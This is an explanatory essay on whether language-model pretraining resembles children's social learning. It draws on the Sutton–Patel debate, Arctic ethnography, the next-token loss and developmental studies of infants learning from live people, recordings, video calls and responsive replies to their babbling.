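# How Children's Social Learning Differs from Pretraining Language Models on Text

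## The argument from children's imitation to language models

Children learn much of what they know by watching, listening to, copying and questioning other people, which psychologists call social learning. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also get most of their knowledge from people, but they get it from text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of human writing. Researchers often call both processes imitation, and some defend pretraining by arguing that if humans begin by copying their elders, it is sensible for a machine to begin by copying human writing. Critics reply that the two processes have little in common besides the name.

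The disagreement became public in September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards that follow its own actions. He objected that language models learn from records of what a person did in some situation, and never from the results of their own actions. Patel offered children as a counterexample. He thought that they first try to shape their mouths the way their mothers do and repeat words before they understand them, and that they learn from experience later.

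Sutton disagreed. He said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes around in their first six months, and nobody gives them examples of the right eye movement. An infant may want to make a sound it has heard, but for the action itself "there's no targets". An infant who hears "ba" learns what sound to aim for, but not which commands to the lips and tongue produce it, whereas a system in supervised learning receives the correct output for every input. (The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes bases a separate argument about mechanism on the difference between observing an act and performing it.) Sutton also held that psychologists know of no basic animal learning process called imitation, and that school starts too late and is too specific to humans to base a theory on.

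Patel then cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and gave the example of hunting seals in the Arctic. Nobody can reason through all the steps of such a hunt, so a young hunter has to start by imitating elders and can make adjustments later. Sutton said he thought about it the same way, but that cultural learning was "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". To some extent the two men wanted to explain different things. Patel was asking why humans are the only animals that can reach the moon, while Sutton thought that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton described his outlook as ordinary and everyone else's as a bit weird.

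### The seal hunt

Patel told the story loosely and included bait. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) gives the full version. Central Inuit hunters ambush seals at the breathing holes the animals keep open through the winter ice. The hunters camp where snow covers the ice, because otherwise the seals would hear their footsteps, and they work as a team to watch as many holes as they can. At a hole, the hunter breaks the icy cover with one end of the harpoon, sniffs to check that a seal still uses the hole, and feels out the shape of the chamber below with a long curved piece of antler to plan the thrust. The hunter then covers most of the hole with snow, tethers a bit of down over the gap and stands motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours. When the down stirs, the hunter strikes with full weight, then holds a sinew line attached to the detachable harpoon head until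 the seal tires.

Boyd and colleagues think a clever newcomer could not invent the skills needed to live in the Arctic. In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships at King William Island, in the heart of Netsilik Inuit territory. The expedition had a select crew, three years' food and an extensive library. The men had two years to work out how to live there, but they all died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904 and survived, having learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. Boyd and colleagues also cite the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, who lost their older, more knowledgeable members to an epidemic in the 1820s. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. They remembered kayaks, fish spears and bows but could not make them, and went without for some forty years until migrants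 from Baffin Island brought the tools back.

Sutton's description of cultural learning as a "small thing" is hard to accept if it refers to results. Franklin's men had the full human ability to learn by trial and error, yet they could not feed themselves. Sutton may still be right about the mechanism, since cultural learning could use the same basic processes that a squirrel has.

Trial and error can also mislead. Bitter cassava contains cyanide, and a light rinse improves the taste long before it removes the danger, as Henrich explained in Patel's *Joseph Henrich*. Only the long procedure that South American populations developed makes the root safe. A cook who stopped when the root tasted right would be responding sensibly to feedback, but would slowly poison the household. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, some good practices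 have to survive despite individual intelligence. But the same paper gives individual learning, creativity, selective imitation and teaching a key role in how such practices evolve, so even theorists of cultural inheritance do not describe the process as pure copying.

Arctic children also did more than watch. The anthropologist Asen Balikci reported that Netsilik children learned exclusively by observation and imitation, with no formal teaching, but *Children and innovation* notes that these children also had toys and room to experiment with them. The ages of good hunters also suggest that watching is not enough. Henrich told Patel that men in foraging societies reach their physical peak in their early twenties, but the best hunters are between 36 and 40, and at 18 a hunter does not yet bring in enough to feed himself. Henrich attributes this to knowledge of tracks and animal behaviour.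 We cannot tell from the ages alone how much of that knowledge came from elders and how much from twenty years of failed hunts.

### What a model does in pretraining

A language model's situation is very different. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, describe language models as statistical models that break a huge body of human text into words and estimate how probable long sequences of them are. That lets a model predict which word comes next. During training, the model receives the start of a text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then looks up the token that did follow and charges a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to it. The average penalty is the loss:

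L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over all positions. Suppose the text is "Seals breathe through holes", with one token per word, and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.02, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.25 in turn. The penalties are 3.91, 2.30, 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 2.07. If a small change to the model's internal numbers raised the probability of "holes" to 0.50, the loss would fall to 1.90. Pretraining consists of a vast number of such changes.

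The model's predictions do not change the text. If the model had given "ice" a probability of 0.60 as the fourth word, the text would still read "holes", the next prediction would still start from "holes", and no author would ask what the model meant or rephrase the sentence more simply. Sutton told Patel that this is why next-token prediction does not count as a goal: "if you predict them, you don't influence them". The formula also has no term for truth. If the text had read "Seals breathe through gills", the same calculation would have raised the probability of "gills". If a model learns the right answer about seals, it does so because that answer helps to predict the rest of what people wrote.

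### Two meanings of imitation

Whether the seal hunt supports this procedure at all depends on how some terms are defined. Social learning, the broadest term, covers learning influenced by observing or interacting with another individual or that individual's products. The definition includes products because animals learn from them too. *The fourth dimension of tool use* argues that artefacts left over from others' activity help newcomers learn technical skills. In psychology, imitation means copying what a demonstrator does, while emulation means reproducing the demonstrator's result by means the learner works out alone. For example, a child who has watched someone open a box by sliding a bolt could imitate by sliding the bolt or emulate by prising the lid off with a spoon. In machine learning, "imitation" means training a system to reproduce recorded behaviour.

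Pretraining is social learning because the model learns from text that people produced. It is imitation in the machine-learning sense, but it is less clearly imitation in the psychologist's sense, because the model reproduces an author's words by internal steps that nobody demonstrated. With respect to the thinking behind the words, pretraining looks more like emulation.

Patel never set out the argument from children as a list of premises, but it comes to something like this:

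1. Much human skill rests on knowledge that nobody could work out alone in a lifetime.
2. People first get that knowledge by imitating those who have it, and then improve on it through experience.
3. Pretraining is imitation of people.
4. Whatever makes imitation a good first stage for people is present in pretraining as well.
5. So pretraining is a good first stage for a machine that will go on to learn from experience.

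The Arctic evidence supports premise 1 well, and Sutton seems to grant it. Sutton rejects premise 2 for infants and accepts it for hunters, but gives it less weight than Patel does. Premise 3 is true by the machine-learning definition. The remaining premise, premise 4, requires the two kinds of imitation to be alike in whatever respect makes imitation useful to the learner. If a young hunter benefits only from copying behaviour that others have refined, a model could get the same benefit from text. If the benefit comes from the adult's presence and replies, from watching the adult's hands, or from the hunter's own failed attempts, then the seal hunt is not evidence in favour of pretraining.

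In October 2025, Patel gave up part of premise 4 in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He agreed that people do not learn their culture by predicting tokens. But he said they do not collect a well-defined numerical reward either, and he thought the way each generation takes over language, law and technology was closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning from scratch. He suggested that supervised learning might be to human cultural learning what planes are to birds. He also proposed that imitation is just reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each episode lasts one token and the reward depends on how good the prediction was.

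I find that last proposal less helpful than it sounds because it leaves out the features Sutton cares about. A reinforcement learner receives a reward based on how well its action worked, and the action affects what it encounters next. In pretraining, the text supplies the correct next token regardless of what the model predicts, and the prediction doesn't affect what text the model sees next.

The comparison with planes is better, but it makes the resemblance to children irrelevant, since people judge an aeroplane by whether it flies rather than by how closely it resembles a bird. Most of Patel's remaining evidence is also about performance. AlphaGo, a Go program that started from human games, was already superhuman, though AlphaZero later did better without them and with much more computing power. Language models given reinforcement learning after pretraining have won gold at the International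 Mathematical Olympiad, and Patel says nobody yet knows how to reach that level without pretraining. This is a good reason to think pretraining is useful, whether or not children imitate.

### Three conclusions, six differences

The human case might show only that inherited knowledge matters, or it might also show that copying is a good way to acquire it. Franklin and the Polar Inuit are strong evidence for the first claim. Cassava is the best evidence for the second, since a cook who follows every step without knowing why does better than one who improvises. Amundsen is weaker evidence for copying, because he may have learned much from the Netsilik by asking questions and being corrected.

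None of these cases tests whether copying from static text is a good way to acquire knowledge, which is the conclusion that would most support pretraining. Franklin's library isn't evidence either way, because nothing suggests that its books described Netsilik methods. Literate people do learn a great deal from books, but they start with a language, a body and purposes that they did not get from reading.

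A child learning beside an adult and a model in pretraining differ in at least six ways that could matter.

| Difference | Child beside an adult | Model in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Live source | The adult is there, and the child can see where the adult is looking | The author is absent |
| Contingent response | The adult's next move depends on what the child has just done | The next token is the same whatever the model predicted |
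| Visible process | The child sees the steps in order, mistakes included | The text is mostly finished work, with steps only where somebody wrote them down |
| Body and senses | The child sees, touches and moves | The model receives tokens |
| Feedback on own attempts | The child tries the thing, and the world or the adult shows how it went | The loss scores predictions of other people's words |
| Motive for copying | The child copies some people, in some matters, for some purpose | The loss treats a token the same way whoever wrote it |

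Nautilus' *When Kids Talk to Machines* (2024) illustrates how much a live source can contribute. In one experiment, an adult looked into a bucket and said "It's a modi!" while toddlers of 16 to 19 months were looking at a toy. The toddlers typically checked the adult's gaze and took the word to name the object hidden in the bucket. When a voice says a word over a loudspeaker, children are reluctant to attach it to what they are looking at. The same essay reports that children's language input is four to five orders of magnitude smaller than what an early ChatGPT model needed. The size of this gap does not show which difference in the table explains it, and some of it may be due to the brain that a child starts with.

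The last row is about the order in which reward learning and imitation arise. Patel says evolution produced an agent that learns from reward and can choose when to imitate. AI developers instead build a pure imitator first and hope that later reinforcement learning will turn it into a coherent agent with goals.

### Gopnik's cultural technologies

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, agrees with Patel that learning from others is the human superpower and with Sutton that language models do not learn the way children do. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue that these models are best understood as cultural technologies, which help people pass knowledge to one another, and that people who ask whether the models are intelligent agents overlook this. Earlier cultural technologies include writing, print and libraries. In Conversations with Tyler's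 *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen said that GPT-5 would beat him in an economics test, and Gopnik asked him whether he or the Berkeley library knows more.

Gopnik thinks children are doing something else. She has a video of her son at two with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs the avocado, picks it up and turns it over, and much of this gets no food into his mouth. She sees a small experimenter finding out how things work. A language model's objective, by contrast, "isn't about truth in the way that it is for even a little baby". Imitation and discovery depend on each other. Farrell and colleagues write, "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation", and somebody had to discover that a scrap of down would reveal a seal before anyone could copy the technique.

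This correctly describes the pretraining loss, as the sentence about gills shows, but it does not settle what a model trained on that loss can do. In *Conversations with Tyler*, Cowen said that reasoning models were already proving theorems and solving problems he had just made up. Gopnik answered that they reproduce patterns of reasoning found in text, and that she would be impressed if they designed experiments that revealed something new. Events since then have favoured Cowen, at least on new mathematics. But *AI as Social Technology*, a later paper that builds on the same work, still calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

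A lack of truth-seeking does not separate pretraining from human cultural learning in general, though it may separate pretraining from a two-year-old learning about an avocado. The Hadza of Tanzania make good bows, but Henrich told Patel that they could not say much when researchers asked about other kinds of wood, because they had only ever made bows the way they had learned to. People who learn this way are not testing a theory of bows, but they inherit a sound design because earlier generations kept what worked.

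Gopnik's own account of how older children learn skills allows for a lot of copying. She said on Conversations with Tyler that school-age children learn well through a kind of apprenticeship, as in music and sport, where a teacher shows examples of the skill, the child tries it, and the teacher says, sometimes quite rudely, what was wrong with the attempt.

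## Young children learning from live people, recordings and video calls

A recording is the closest thing in developmental psychology to a static corpus. It preserves a speaker's words and voice, and often the face, but it doesn't respond to the child. Psychologists have often compared children taught in person with children shown a film of the same lesson. When the children who watch the film learn less, the live person must have added something, though it can be hard to tell what.

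### Five hours of Mandarin

The best-known of these experiments is about speech sounds. Young infants can tell apart the sounds of any language, but between six and twelve months they get much worse at hearing differences that their own language does not use. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) tested whether a little contact with a foreign language could reverse this decline.

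In one study, 32 American nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes were randomly assigned to hear Mandarin or English, half in each group. Each infant attended twelve 25-minute laboratory sessions over four weeks, five hours in all. Four native speakers took turns sitting about three feet from a group of one to three infants, reading children's books for ten minutes and playing with toys for fifteen. They used the high-pitched, exaggerated speech adults use with babies, made eye contact and called the infants by name. Infants in the Mandarin group heard about 33,000 syllables on average.

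The test used two Mandarin consonants, written x and q in pinyin. The researchers synthesised two syllables that differed only in how quickly the consonant reached full loudness, which took about 100 milliseconds for x and 30 for q. Each baby heard x over and over. If the sound changed to q and the baby turned to look, a mechanical bear pounded a drum or a mechanical monkey played the cymbals. About half of the 30 trials contained no change. Each baby's score was the average of the percentage of changes it caught and the percentage of unchanged trials on which it did not turn, so guessing would give 50%.

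The infants who had heard Mandarin scored 65.7% and those who had heard English scored 56.7%. Both groups did equally well on the English sounds r and l. The Mandarin group's score did not differ significantly from that of babies in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives. Infants tested up to twelve days after their last session did no worse than those tested sooner.

In a second experiment, Kuhl and colleagues replaced the live speakers with DVDs of the same four people using the same books and toys, filmed in close-up from where an infant would have sat. Sixteen infants watched the DVDs and another sixteen heard only the soundtrack. Neither group learned, and their scores did not differ from each other or from those of the infants who had heard only English. Both groups did significantly worse than the infants who had met the speakers.

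The DVDs gave each infant about 50,000 Mandarin syllables, about 50% more than the live sessions. The two test syllables made up 7.0% of the syllables on the DVDs and 6.5% in the live sessions, so each infant heard roughly 3,500 examples of the critical sounds from the recordings or 2,150 from the live speakers. The infants who watched the DVDs still showed no detectable learning on the test.

Kuhl and colleagues randomly assigned infants within each experiment, but not between the live speakers and the recordings. Only ten of the sixteen infants in the live Mandarin group finished the sessions and the test, compared with fifteen who watched the films and thirteen who heard the soundtrack. If the restless infants dropped out, the remaining ten may have been unusually good learners. The English group lost five of its sixteen infants, so dropout does not easily explain why live Mandarin worked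 better than live English, but it could still exaggerate the gap between live speakers and recordings.

### Attention, company and control

The infants also paid less attention to the recordings. An assistant watched every session on a monitor and rated each infant's visual attention from 1 to 5. The average was 3.53 for live Mandarin, 2.79 for the films and 1.48 for the soundtrack. The infants who got recordings may have learned less simply because they were bored.

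Kuhl and colleagues note that the infants who saw films attended more than those who heard only the soundtrack, but learned no more. This does not rule out boredom as an explanation. An assistant rated attention by how much the infants looked at the screen, and babies have little reason to look at a blank screen, so a low rating is poor evidence of how well they listened. Attention might also have to reach some minimum before it affects learning.

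The researchers suggest that a live person attracts an infant's attention and motivates learning. A live person also shows what the words are about, they suggest, since adults look at the toy they are naming and infants follow their gaze. The films kept some of that information because the book or toy was in view, but a filmed speaker cannot look at something the baby has just picked up.

*Do the Eyes Have It?* (Çetinçelik, Rowland and Snijders, 2021) reviewed 77 articles on eye gaze and infant language. It found considerable evidence that gaze helps infants attach words to objects, but little research on whether it helps with speech sounds. It also describes a study by Yu and colleagues, in which periods of shared attention between parent and infant predicted later vocabulary only if the infant kept looking at the object. The infant's sustained attention predicted vocabulary whether or not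 the parent was attending too. These findings are correlational, but they fit the idea that an adult helps largely by keeping the infant interested.

Similarly, a 2018 experiment by Lytle, Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl found that infants learned better from language videos when they watched with another infant than when they watched alone. The evidence came from the infants' neural responses, so it is hard to compare directly with the head-turn scores. According to UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018), the researchers think that a social partner raises arousal, which in turn increases learning. The other infant could not teach the language or make the speaker on the screen respond, so if the result holds up, company helped infants learn from a recording without making it more interactive.

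Some of the bird research that Kuhl and colleagues cite suggests that control over when a song plays also matters for learning. Young zebra finches normally need to interact with an adult bird to learn its song, but young birds that could press a key to play a recording learned from it without a tutor.

Infants can learn from recordings in some circumstances. Kuhl and colleagues acknowledge that infants pick up sound patterns from audio alone when researchers play them a small set of artificial syllables. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes infants of eight to ten months who regained sensitivity to the faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and twelve-month-olds who regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home. Kuhl's infants had a harder task because they had to find two consonants among tens of thousands of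 ordinary syllables from four speakers. The Mandarin result therefore does not mean that infants always need a live person for perceptual learning.

### The video deficit

Kuhl later replicated the finding on learning from live tutors, using Spanish tutors and a brain measure of discrimination. The contrast with recordings has less support. Strouse and Samson (2021), in *Learning from video*, gathered 59 reports that compared video with face-to-face teaching, and only the Mandarin experiment measured the ability to tell speech sounds apart. They estimated its effect at 1.39 standard deviations. The standard error implies a range from about 0.5 to 2.3, so the true effect could be much smaller.

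Young children tend to learn less from video than from a live person, a pattern psychologists call the video deficit. Across 122 effect sizes from children up to age six, Strouse and Samson found an average deficit of about half a standard deviation. Education Week (2020) illustrates this with a hypothetical test on which children taught by video score at the 50th percentile and those taught in person score at the 69th. Strouse and Samson warn that publication bias and weak studies may have inflated the estimate.

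The deficit was 0.63 standard deviations for children under three and 0.25 for older children, though the margin of error around the older group's figure extended almost to zero. The average deficit also varied by task, from 0.27 for language learning to 0.58 for imitation and 1.00 for object retrieval, in which a child typically watches an adult hide a toy on screen and then has to find it in a real room.

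The deficit was no smaller for live video than for prerecorded video. The estimate for live video was larger (0.82 against 0.49), though not significantly. This comparison is a limited test of whether responses matter, because in most of these studies "live" meant only that the child saw events as they happened. Of the fifteen effects for live video listed in Strouse and Samson's supplement, ten came from one-way feeds, in which the adult on the screen had no information about what the child was doing.

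The other five came from two-way feeds. A plain average of the listed effects gives a deficit of about 1.2 standard deviations for one-way video and 0.2 for two-way video. But all the two-way studies were about language, where the deficit is small anyway, while the one-way studies were mostly about finding hidden objects, where it is large. The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence on whether a responsive person on a screen teaches better than a recording.

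### Two experiments with video calls

Over a video call, a person can respond to a child without being physically present. In 2014, Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff used video calls to teach invented verbs to children aged 24 to 30 months. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes how an experimenter performed an unfamiliar action, such as turning a toy in an odd way, while saying "I'm meeping this toy". Some children saw this in person and others over a video call. In both cases, the experimenter first played with the children and used their names.

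A third group of children, the yoked control, watched a recording of the experimenter's video call with a different child. The recorded experimenter still paused, smiled and replied, but in response to the other child's behaviour. The call and the recording both show lively behaviour, so if children learn only from the call, it must matter that the experimenter is responding to them.

Children learned the verbs in person and over the video call, but not from the yoked recording. This does not show that a call works as well as a visit. Strouse and Samson calculated a difference of 0.31 standard deviations in favour of the live experimenter, with a margin of error wide enough that the call's disadvantage could be large or zero.

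Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018), in *Let's Chat*, ran a larger experiment and got a different result. They taught one new noun to 176 children, half of them about 24 months old and half about 30 months. The task resembles the bucket experiment described earlier. The speaker put one unfamiliar object in an opaque bucket and another in a transparent bin, looked into one container and said four short sentences about a "modi". The speaker also looked into the other container and talked just as enthusiastically about "something".

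The speaker was either in the room or on a screen, and was either responsive or unresponsive. A responsive speaker used the child's name and waited if the child became distracted. An unresponsive one smiled at scripted moments and kept talking even if the child became distracted, including when sitting across the table. Another researcher then presented real objects and asked the child for the modi four times, so a child who guessed would score 2 on average.

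| Speaker | Score at 24 months | Score at 30 months | Time watching at 24 months | Time watching at 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.64* | 3.09* | 87.5% | 95.3% |
| In the room, unresponsive | 1.95 | 2.95* | 82.2% | 91.8% |
| On screen, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 | 95.8% | 97.6% |
| On screen, unresponsive | 2.18 | 2.00 | 95.9% | 90.2% |

\* Reliably better than guessing.

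The older children scored significantly higher in person than on video, and responsiveness made no significant difference. They learned even from a person in the room who ignored them, but did not reliably learn from a person on a screen who responded to them. The younger children beat chance only with a responsive person in the room. Their scores did not differ significantly between conditions, however, so the experiment does not establish that they needed both presence and response.

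Attention is a poor explanation here. According to the table, the 24-month-olds watched the screen about 96% of the time and the live speaker about 85%, although the article's text describes them as watching the live speaker more. Children who watched more did not score higher in either age group.

Both experiments can be right because they asked children to use what they had learned in different ways. Roseberry and colleagues taught and tested their verbs on a screen. Children looked at two *Sesame Beginnings* clips side by side, and the researchers recorded whether they picked out the one that showed the right action. In Troseth's experiment, only children in the video groups had to apply a word learned from a flat picture to a solid object. The children taught in person might therefore have done better because the objects were in the room with them.

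In several studies that Troseth and colleagues discuss, infants and toddlers had trouble with a puzzle when they saw the demonstration on a screen and then had to use real pieces, and also when they saw real pieces and then had to work on a screen. A lack of social contact cannot explain the second case. In an earlier study with the "modi" task, more children learned the word from video when their parents simply pointed out that the objects on television were the same as those in the room.

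The studies also differed in how often children heard the new words, with twelve repetitions of each verb in Roseberry's and four of the noun in Troseth's. Roseberry's children also had a chance to play with the person on the screen before the lesson began. An experiment that Troseth and colleagues published in 2006 had shown how much this can matter. After five minutes of conversation and games over closed-circuit television, 24-month-olds followed the on-screen adult's directions to a hidden toy about as well as children who heard the directions in person, even though they had to use information from a screen in a real room.

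Troseth and colleagues suspect that toddlers have learned to treat television as irrelevant to them. They collected the data for the "modi" experiment before video calls were common, and 92% of the children regularly watched television, where nobody answers them. A few replies during a short lesson may not change a child's mind about that, but a proper game beforehand might. On this account, a response helps partly because the child can tell from it that the person on the screen is talking to them.

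### Older learners and language models

The deficit in learning from video does not last. Gaudreau, King and colleagues (2020) reported in *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* that preschoolers were at no disadvantage even with a recording that only imitated responsiveness.

The advantage of a live teacher can reverse in adults. Martin, Underwood and Molinaro (2019), in *I'm Doing Better on My Own*, taught lists of twelve rare English words to Spanish university students. A teacher held up pictures and named them, either in the room or on video, and a third version used only the teacher's voice and a slide show. The students recalled 32.8% of the words from the video, 23.5% from the slide show and 21.1% from the teacher in the room. A second experiment produced the same pattern, including with new words in the students' own language.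 Martin and colleagues think the teacher's presence made the students perform worse, as an observer often does when adults attempt something difficult. The video had almost the same content as the live lesson, so differences between the learners must mostly explain why a live teacher helps toddlers but hindered these students.

Speech models provide a more direct test of what recordings contain. In *A phonetic model of non-native spoken word processing*, Matusevych, Kamper and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on recorded English and varying amounts of recorded Mandarin, without anyone interacting with it. They then tested it on the pair of consonants Kuhl had used. When Mandarin made up a tenth of the training data, the error rate was 1.6 percentage points lower than that of a network trained only on English, but the difference was not significant. The error rate was 2.2 points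 lower with a quarter Mandarin and 3.5 points lower with half, and both differences were significant.

The network did, however, have help that infants lack. Its training data consisted of pairs of recordings of the same word, and it learned to reconstruct one from the other. *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language* (2024) examines models that learn from recordings without this pairing. After 10,000 training steps, these models' internal states allowed researchers to identify Mandarin consonants and tones more accurately than standard measurements of the sound did. Unlike children, who become sensitive to tones earlier than to consonants, the models showed no obvious difference between the two.

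Kuhl has since written that infant language learning at this age depends on a computational factor and a social one. The speech models have only the computational factor, yet they learned something about the consonants that Kuhl's infants did not learn from DVDs. The Mandarin experiment is therefore weak evidence against pretraining. It shows that nine-month-olds did not use the information in a recording, but a different kind of learner might use it well.

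Ignoring recordings may even help infants. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a preference for live humans keeps infants learning from speech instead of from birdcalls and slamming doors. Developers solve that problem for a language model by choosing its text, and the pretraining loss then counts every token, even though the author never replies to the model. If live people help infants mainly by holding their attention and marking some sounds as worth learning, pretraining does not need them.

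The fact that the deficit fades with age supports this conclusion less than it first appears to. Martin's students could learn words from a video because they already knew what words were for, and they had learned that from years of living with other people, which a language model has not had. The speech models are better evidence because they started from nothing, but telling two consonants apart is a very small part of knowing a language.

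Text also leaves out visual information that these recordings kept. Troseth's video showed which container the speaker was looking into, which a child needed to see to work out what a modi was. A transcript of the lesson would contain four sentences about a modi and four about something else, but it wouldn't show which object was which.

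## What a parent's reply does to a baby's babbling

The video-call experiments have given conflicting results on whether a speaker's responses help toddlers learn words, but the evidence about younger babies is more consistent. From about six months babies produce syllables such as "ba" and "da", and an adult nearby often answers. Researchers can change the timing of the answer and see what happens to the babbling.

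### Smiles at the right moment

In 2003 the psychologists Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West studied 30 babies, about eight months old, and their mothers. Science News' *Babble Rousers* describes three ten-minute periods in a room full of toys. In the first, mother and baby played as they liked. In the second, half the mothers smiled, moved closer and touched the baby as soon as it made a sound, but did not speak. The other 15 mothers did the same things when the experimenters told them to through headphones, so their responses usually did not come right after a sound. In the third, everyone played freely again.

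The babies whose mothers responded to their sounds almost immediately began producing more syllables like "da" and "gu". They also breathed more deeply, which made their speech sounds clearer and less nasal. They stayed ahead of the other group in the last ten minutes, although all the babies vocalised less by then. According to the news outlet KSL, the other group's babbling did not change during the session.

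The second group was a yoked control, like the toddlers who watched a recording of another child's video call. Its mothers followed a timetable set by another baby's sounds, so the smiles and touches the two groups got differed only in timing. If badly timed attention had discouraged the control babies, and so made the other group look good by comparison, the control babies' babbling should have got worse.

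Since the mothers kept silent, the babies had nothing to imitate. This fits Sutton's view that infants learn from the results of their own actions, without anyone supplying the right movement. Sturdy and Nicoladis (2017), in *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?*, interpret the result as operant conditioning, in which a behaviour becomes more common because something rewarding follows it. That explains why the babies babbled more, but it is less clear why they babbled better, because the mothers responded to sounds in general and not only to the good ones. Goldstein told Science News that babies of this age already make complex sounds occasionally, but make them regularly when a caregiver encourages them. The mothers may therefore have led their babies to make more of the complex sounds they were already capable of.

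Goldstein's team got the idea from brown-headed cowbirds. Young males improve their songs by attending to small wing movements that females make when they like what they hear. Michael Owren, a psychologist at Cornell, doubted that babies and cowbirds share a mechanism. Only male cowbirds learn songs and only females instruct them, so the birds may rely on a specialised process.

### Words at the right moment

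Goldstein and his colleague Jennifer Schwade then asked mothers to speak to their nine-and-a-half-month-old babies, either just after the baby babbled or at unrelated times (*Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*, 2008). According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* (Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe, 2022), some mothers said a clear vowel and others said a word that alternated consonants and vowels.

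Babies who heard vowels in reply to their babbling produced more vowels, and those who heard words produced more consonant-vowel syllables. Babies who heard speech at times unrelated to their babbling did not pick up its patterns. The babies who learned copied the form of their mothers' speech but not the particular sounds, so a baby who heard "doggy" might have answered "baba". Terrace and colleagues think the babies could probably make these sounds already and now made them more often.

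The control group heard their own mothers speak in the same room but did not pick up the patterns of that speech, so a live speaker was not enough, at least within one short session. The result doesn't show whether months of badly timed speech would also have no effect.

Evidence over longer periods is harder to interpret. The Acoustical Society of America's *The Birds and the Babies* describes a study that followed 30 infants for several months and found that caregivers' responses sped up their learning of multi-syllable babbling. But adults also respond more to multi-syllable babbling, so advanced babblers get more replies. Programmes that change what parents do avoid some of this problem. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* (Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which encouraging parents to be more responsive from six months led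 to larger vocabularies at 18 months. Prompt spoken replies help, but children may not need them. Sturdy and Nicoladis note that children learn to talk even in some cultures where parents do not address them directly until they start to speak.

### A car that answers

Goldstein's laboratory later tested whether the responder has to be human. The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning* describes how babies of seven and eight months spent ten minutes in a playroom with either a stranger or a remote-controlled car. *Infants and Mobiles* reports that there were 64 babies. For some, the car or stranger responded to babbling as often as the baby's own caregiver did. The car rolled forward and played a vowel sound, while the stranger made a similar sound, smiled and touched the baby's shoulder. For other babies, called "yoked" babies, the car or stranger did the same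 things at times unrelated to their babbling.

The car or stranger then stopped responding for two minutes. Babies in every group became more vocal, but the increase was largest among those who had played with the responsive car. They grabbed the car, moved it and "babbled like crazy at it", Goldstein said. Psychologists call this an extinction burst, a temporary rise in a behaviour when it stops producing its usual result. It suggests that the babies had learned within ten minutes to expect the car to respond. Goldstein thinks babies may not need built-in knowledge of how people act, only "a contingency detector", a way to notice when something responds to what they do.

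Butko and Movellan (2010) describe a similar experiment with a robot whose head was a box with geometric patterns on its sides. Babies in the control group got a replay of the robot's responses to another baby. Babies whose robot responded to them vocalised five times as much.

Diprossimo and colleagues got a weaker result with 30 younger infants, aged five to six months, and a plush monkey that repeated whatever sound the infant made. The infants vocalised more and more over three minutes, but showed no statistically significant burst of vocalising when the experimenter switched the monkey off. The researchers excluded 24 other infants who became upset. They also had no yoked control, so the infants may have become more vocal just because they enjoyed a noisy toy.

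The car experiment is good evidence that a baby can learn to expect a machine to respond. It doesn't show that a machine can improve a baby's speech, because the burst reflects what the babies expected rather than how well they babbled. Goldstein also doubts the experiment would work with two-year-olds. That would fit Troseth's suggestion that toddlers have already learned which things in their lives respond to them.

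### Do parents correct grammar?

Once children start combining words, a parent's reply could also alert them to mistakes. In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported that mothers did not approve of their children's grammatical sentences more often than their ungrammatical ones. This raised a problem for theories of language learning, because it is hard to see why children stop saying "mouses" if nobody tells them it is wrong. They have seldom heard an adult say it, but that doesn't show it is wrong, since they have never heard most correct sentences either. Linguists use the term "negative evidence" for information about which forms are wrong.

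Later researchers looked for less direct corrections. Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, studied recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Parents often checked what a child meant by saying it back in the conventional form. A child who says "want mouses" might hear "You want the mice?" The parent is asking about meaning, but the child can compare the two versions and find the error. If the parent just says "What?", the child can tell that something went wrong but not where.

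Adults reformulated errors significantly more often than they repeated error-free sentences, and at similar rates for mistakes in pronunciation, word choice, word endings and word order. The children sometimes repeated the corrected part or said "yeah". They also objected when the adult had misunderstood them, which suggests they were comparing the adult's version with what they had meant.

Marcus had already objected to earlier claims of this kind in *Negative evidence in language acquisition* (1993). Marcus called parents' replies noisy feedback because an error only makes a given type of reply more or less likely, and argued that children cannot depend on such feedback and must have internal ways to unlearn their mistakes.

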